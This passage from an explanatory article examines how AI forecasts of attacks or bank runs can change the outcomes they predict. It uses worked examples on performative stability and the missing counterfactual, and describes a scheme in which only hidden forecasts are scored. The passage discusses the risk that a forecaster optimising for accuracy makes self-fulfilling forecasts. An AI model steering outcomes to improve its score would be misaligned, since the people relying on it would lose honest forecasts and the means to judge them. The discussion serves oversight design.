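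These findings do not explain the ship report, because the council was meeting again by the time the report circulated and ten examples cannot represent 378. The findings are consistent with CNN's reporting, which Schuler repeats, that the military has no single standard for verifying AI output. The monsoon programme set such a standard before it sent any messages, and rejected the raw AI forecasts because they did not meet it.

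### Forecasts that change the outcome

The monsoon team could score its forecasts because sowing does not change the rain. It stored each forecast publicly when it was made and could check it against rain gauges whether or not farmers had acted on it. The invented town could score its forecast too, because where the residents live does not affect whether the old wall falls.

A forecast of an attack can affect whether the attack happens. If a government believes the forecast and strengthens its defences, the attacker may give up. If the government strikes first, it may start the war it hoped to avoid. "Performative Prediction", a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, studied models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict.

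Suppose that an attack has an 80% chance if nobody reacts, and that higher published forecasts lead to stronger defences. If the published forecast is q, let the actual chance be

0.8 − 0.6q

A forecast of 80% lowers the chance to 32%, so it will look much too high. If the forecaster then publishes 32%, defences weaken and the chance rises to about 61%. Publishing 61% lowers it to about 44%, and the forecasts gradually settle at 50%, the only figure that stays accurate after people react to it.

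Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the outcomes its use produces. They proved that, under certain conditions on the error measure, repeated retraining leads to a stable model when outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In this example, retraining works because a one-point rise in the forecast changes the actual chance by less than one point.

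All-or-nothing decisions can break that condition. Suppose a government mobilises its army whenever the published forecast of an attack is above 50%, and mobilising cuts the chance of attack from 80% to 10%. Any forecast above 50% then makes the true probability 10%, while any other forecast leaves it at 80%, so no published forecast can be right. Permanent decisions are often all-or-nothing; for example, a government either launches a first strike or doesn't.

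Stability also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose that publishing a 95% chance of a bank run would frighten enough customers to make the chance 95%, and that publishing 5% would reassure them enough to make it 5%. Both forecasts would be calibrated, with an expected Brier score of 0.0475. A forecaster that aims only for accuracy would therefore have no reason to prefer the 5% forecast, even though publishing it would make a run much less likely.

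This effect applies to the monsoon forecasts too, to some extent. If millions of farmers hear that the season will be long and plant the same valuable crop, its price may fall. The programme can still score its rain forecasts, but a forecast of farmers' profits would have to account for how farmers respond to it.

### The outcome that nobody sees

Once an institution acts on a forecast, it cannot see what would have happened otherwise, a problem researchers call the missing counterfactual. Suppose a government receives 100 warnings that each give an 80% chance of attack, responds to all of them, and suffers ten attacks. The warnings may have been accurate, in which case the response prevented about 70 attacks. Or the true chance may have been 10%, and the response achieved nothing. Ten attacks would be recorded in either case, so the government cannot tell from that count whether to trust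 the next warning.

In Telangana, villages that did not receive the forecast served as a comparison group. A defence ministry can hardly ignore a random half of its warnings to create one, but it could score the forecaster on events that occur before it responds, such as whether troops reach the border by a certain date. Preset triggers in some long-term plans use measurements in a similar way. A forecaster that predicts troop movements well may not be as good at predicting an attack, but the ministry would at least have a record to examine.

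The ship case falls between the monsoon and attack cases. Inspecting the cargo would have shown whether the chatbot was right without changing what was in the hold. But if the inspection required an armed boarding, the military would have learned the answer by taking the step it might regret. Fortunately, officials could find the error in their own files.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

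Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, has proposed a way to keep a forecaster's influence out of its score. It works as follows:

1. The AI makes a forecast without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the forecast. This might happen 5% of the time.
3. If the forecast is hidden, nobody reads it before the outcome is known, and the AI then receives a score for accuracy.
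4. If the forecast is not hidden, people read it and act as they wish, and the AI receives no score.

The AI can improve its score only by being accurate when its forecast has no influence, so it has no incentive to make a self-fulfilling forecast. In the mobilisation example, its best answer becomes 80%, the chance of attack if nobody reads the warning. This is the figure the government needs, and the AI's score doesn't suffer if the government's response makes the attack less likely.

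However, if the system hides 5% of its forecasts, the government would need about 2,000 forecasts to score 100 of them, and there may never be that many comparable warnings of war. It would also leave one real warning in 20 unread. In the example, each unread warning leaves the chance of attack at 80% when a response would have cut it to 10%. The government could instead hide only forecasts on less serious questions, but it would then have to assume that the system's skill on those questions carries over to warnings of war.

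Hiding one forecast may not be enough, because officials may read a similar model's forecast or reach the same conclusion themselves, then respond and change the outcome. The hidden forecast would then be accurate only if it allowed for that response, and 80% would no longer be the best answer. The method also doesn't predict what would happen if the government struck first or negotiated, which would require a forecast for each action.

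The monsoon team could more easily score forecasts that no farmer could have acted on, because it ran AI models on the weather of 1965 to 1978. Anyone testing a language model this way would need wars too recent to appear in its training data, and would have to exclude crises in which governments had already acted on similar warnings.
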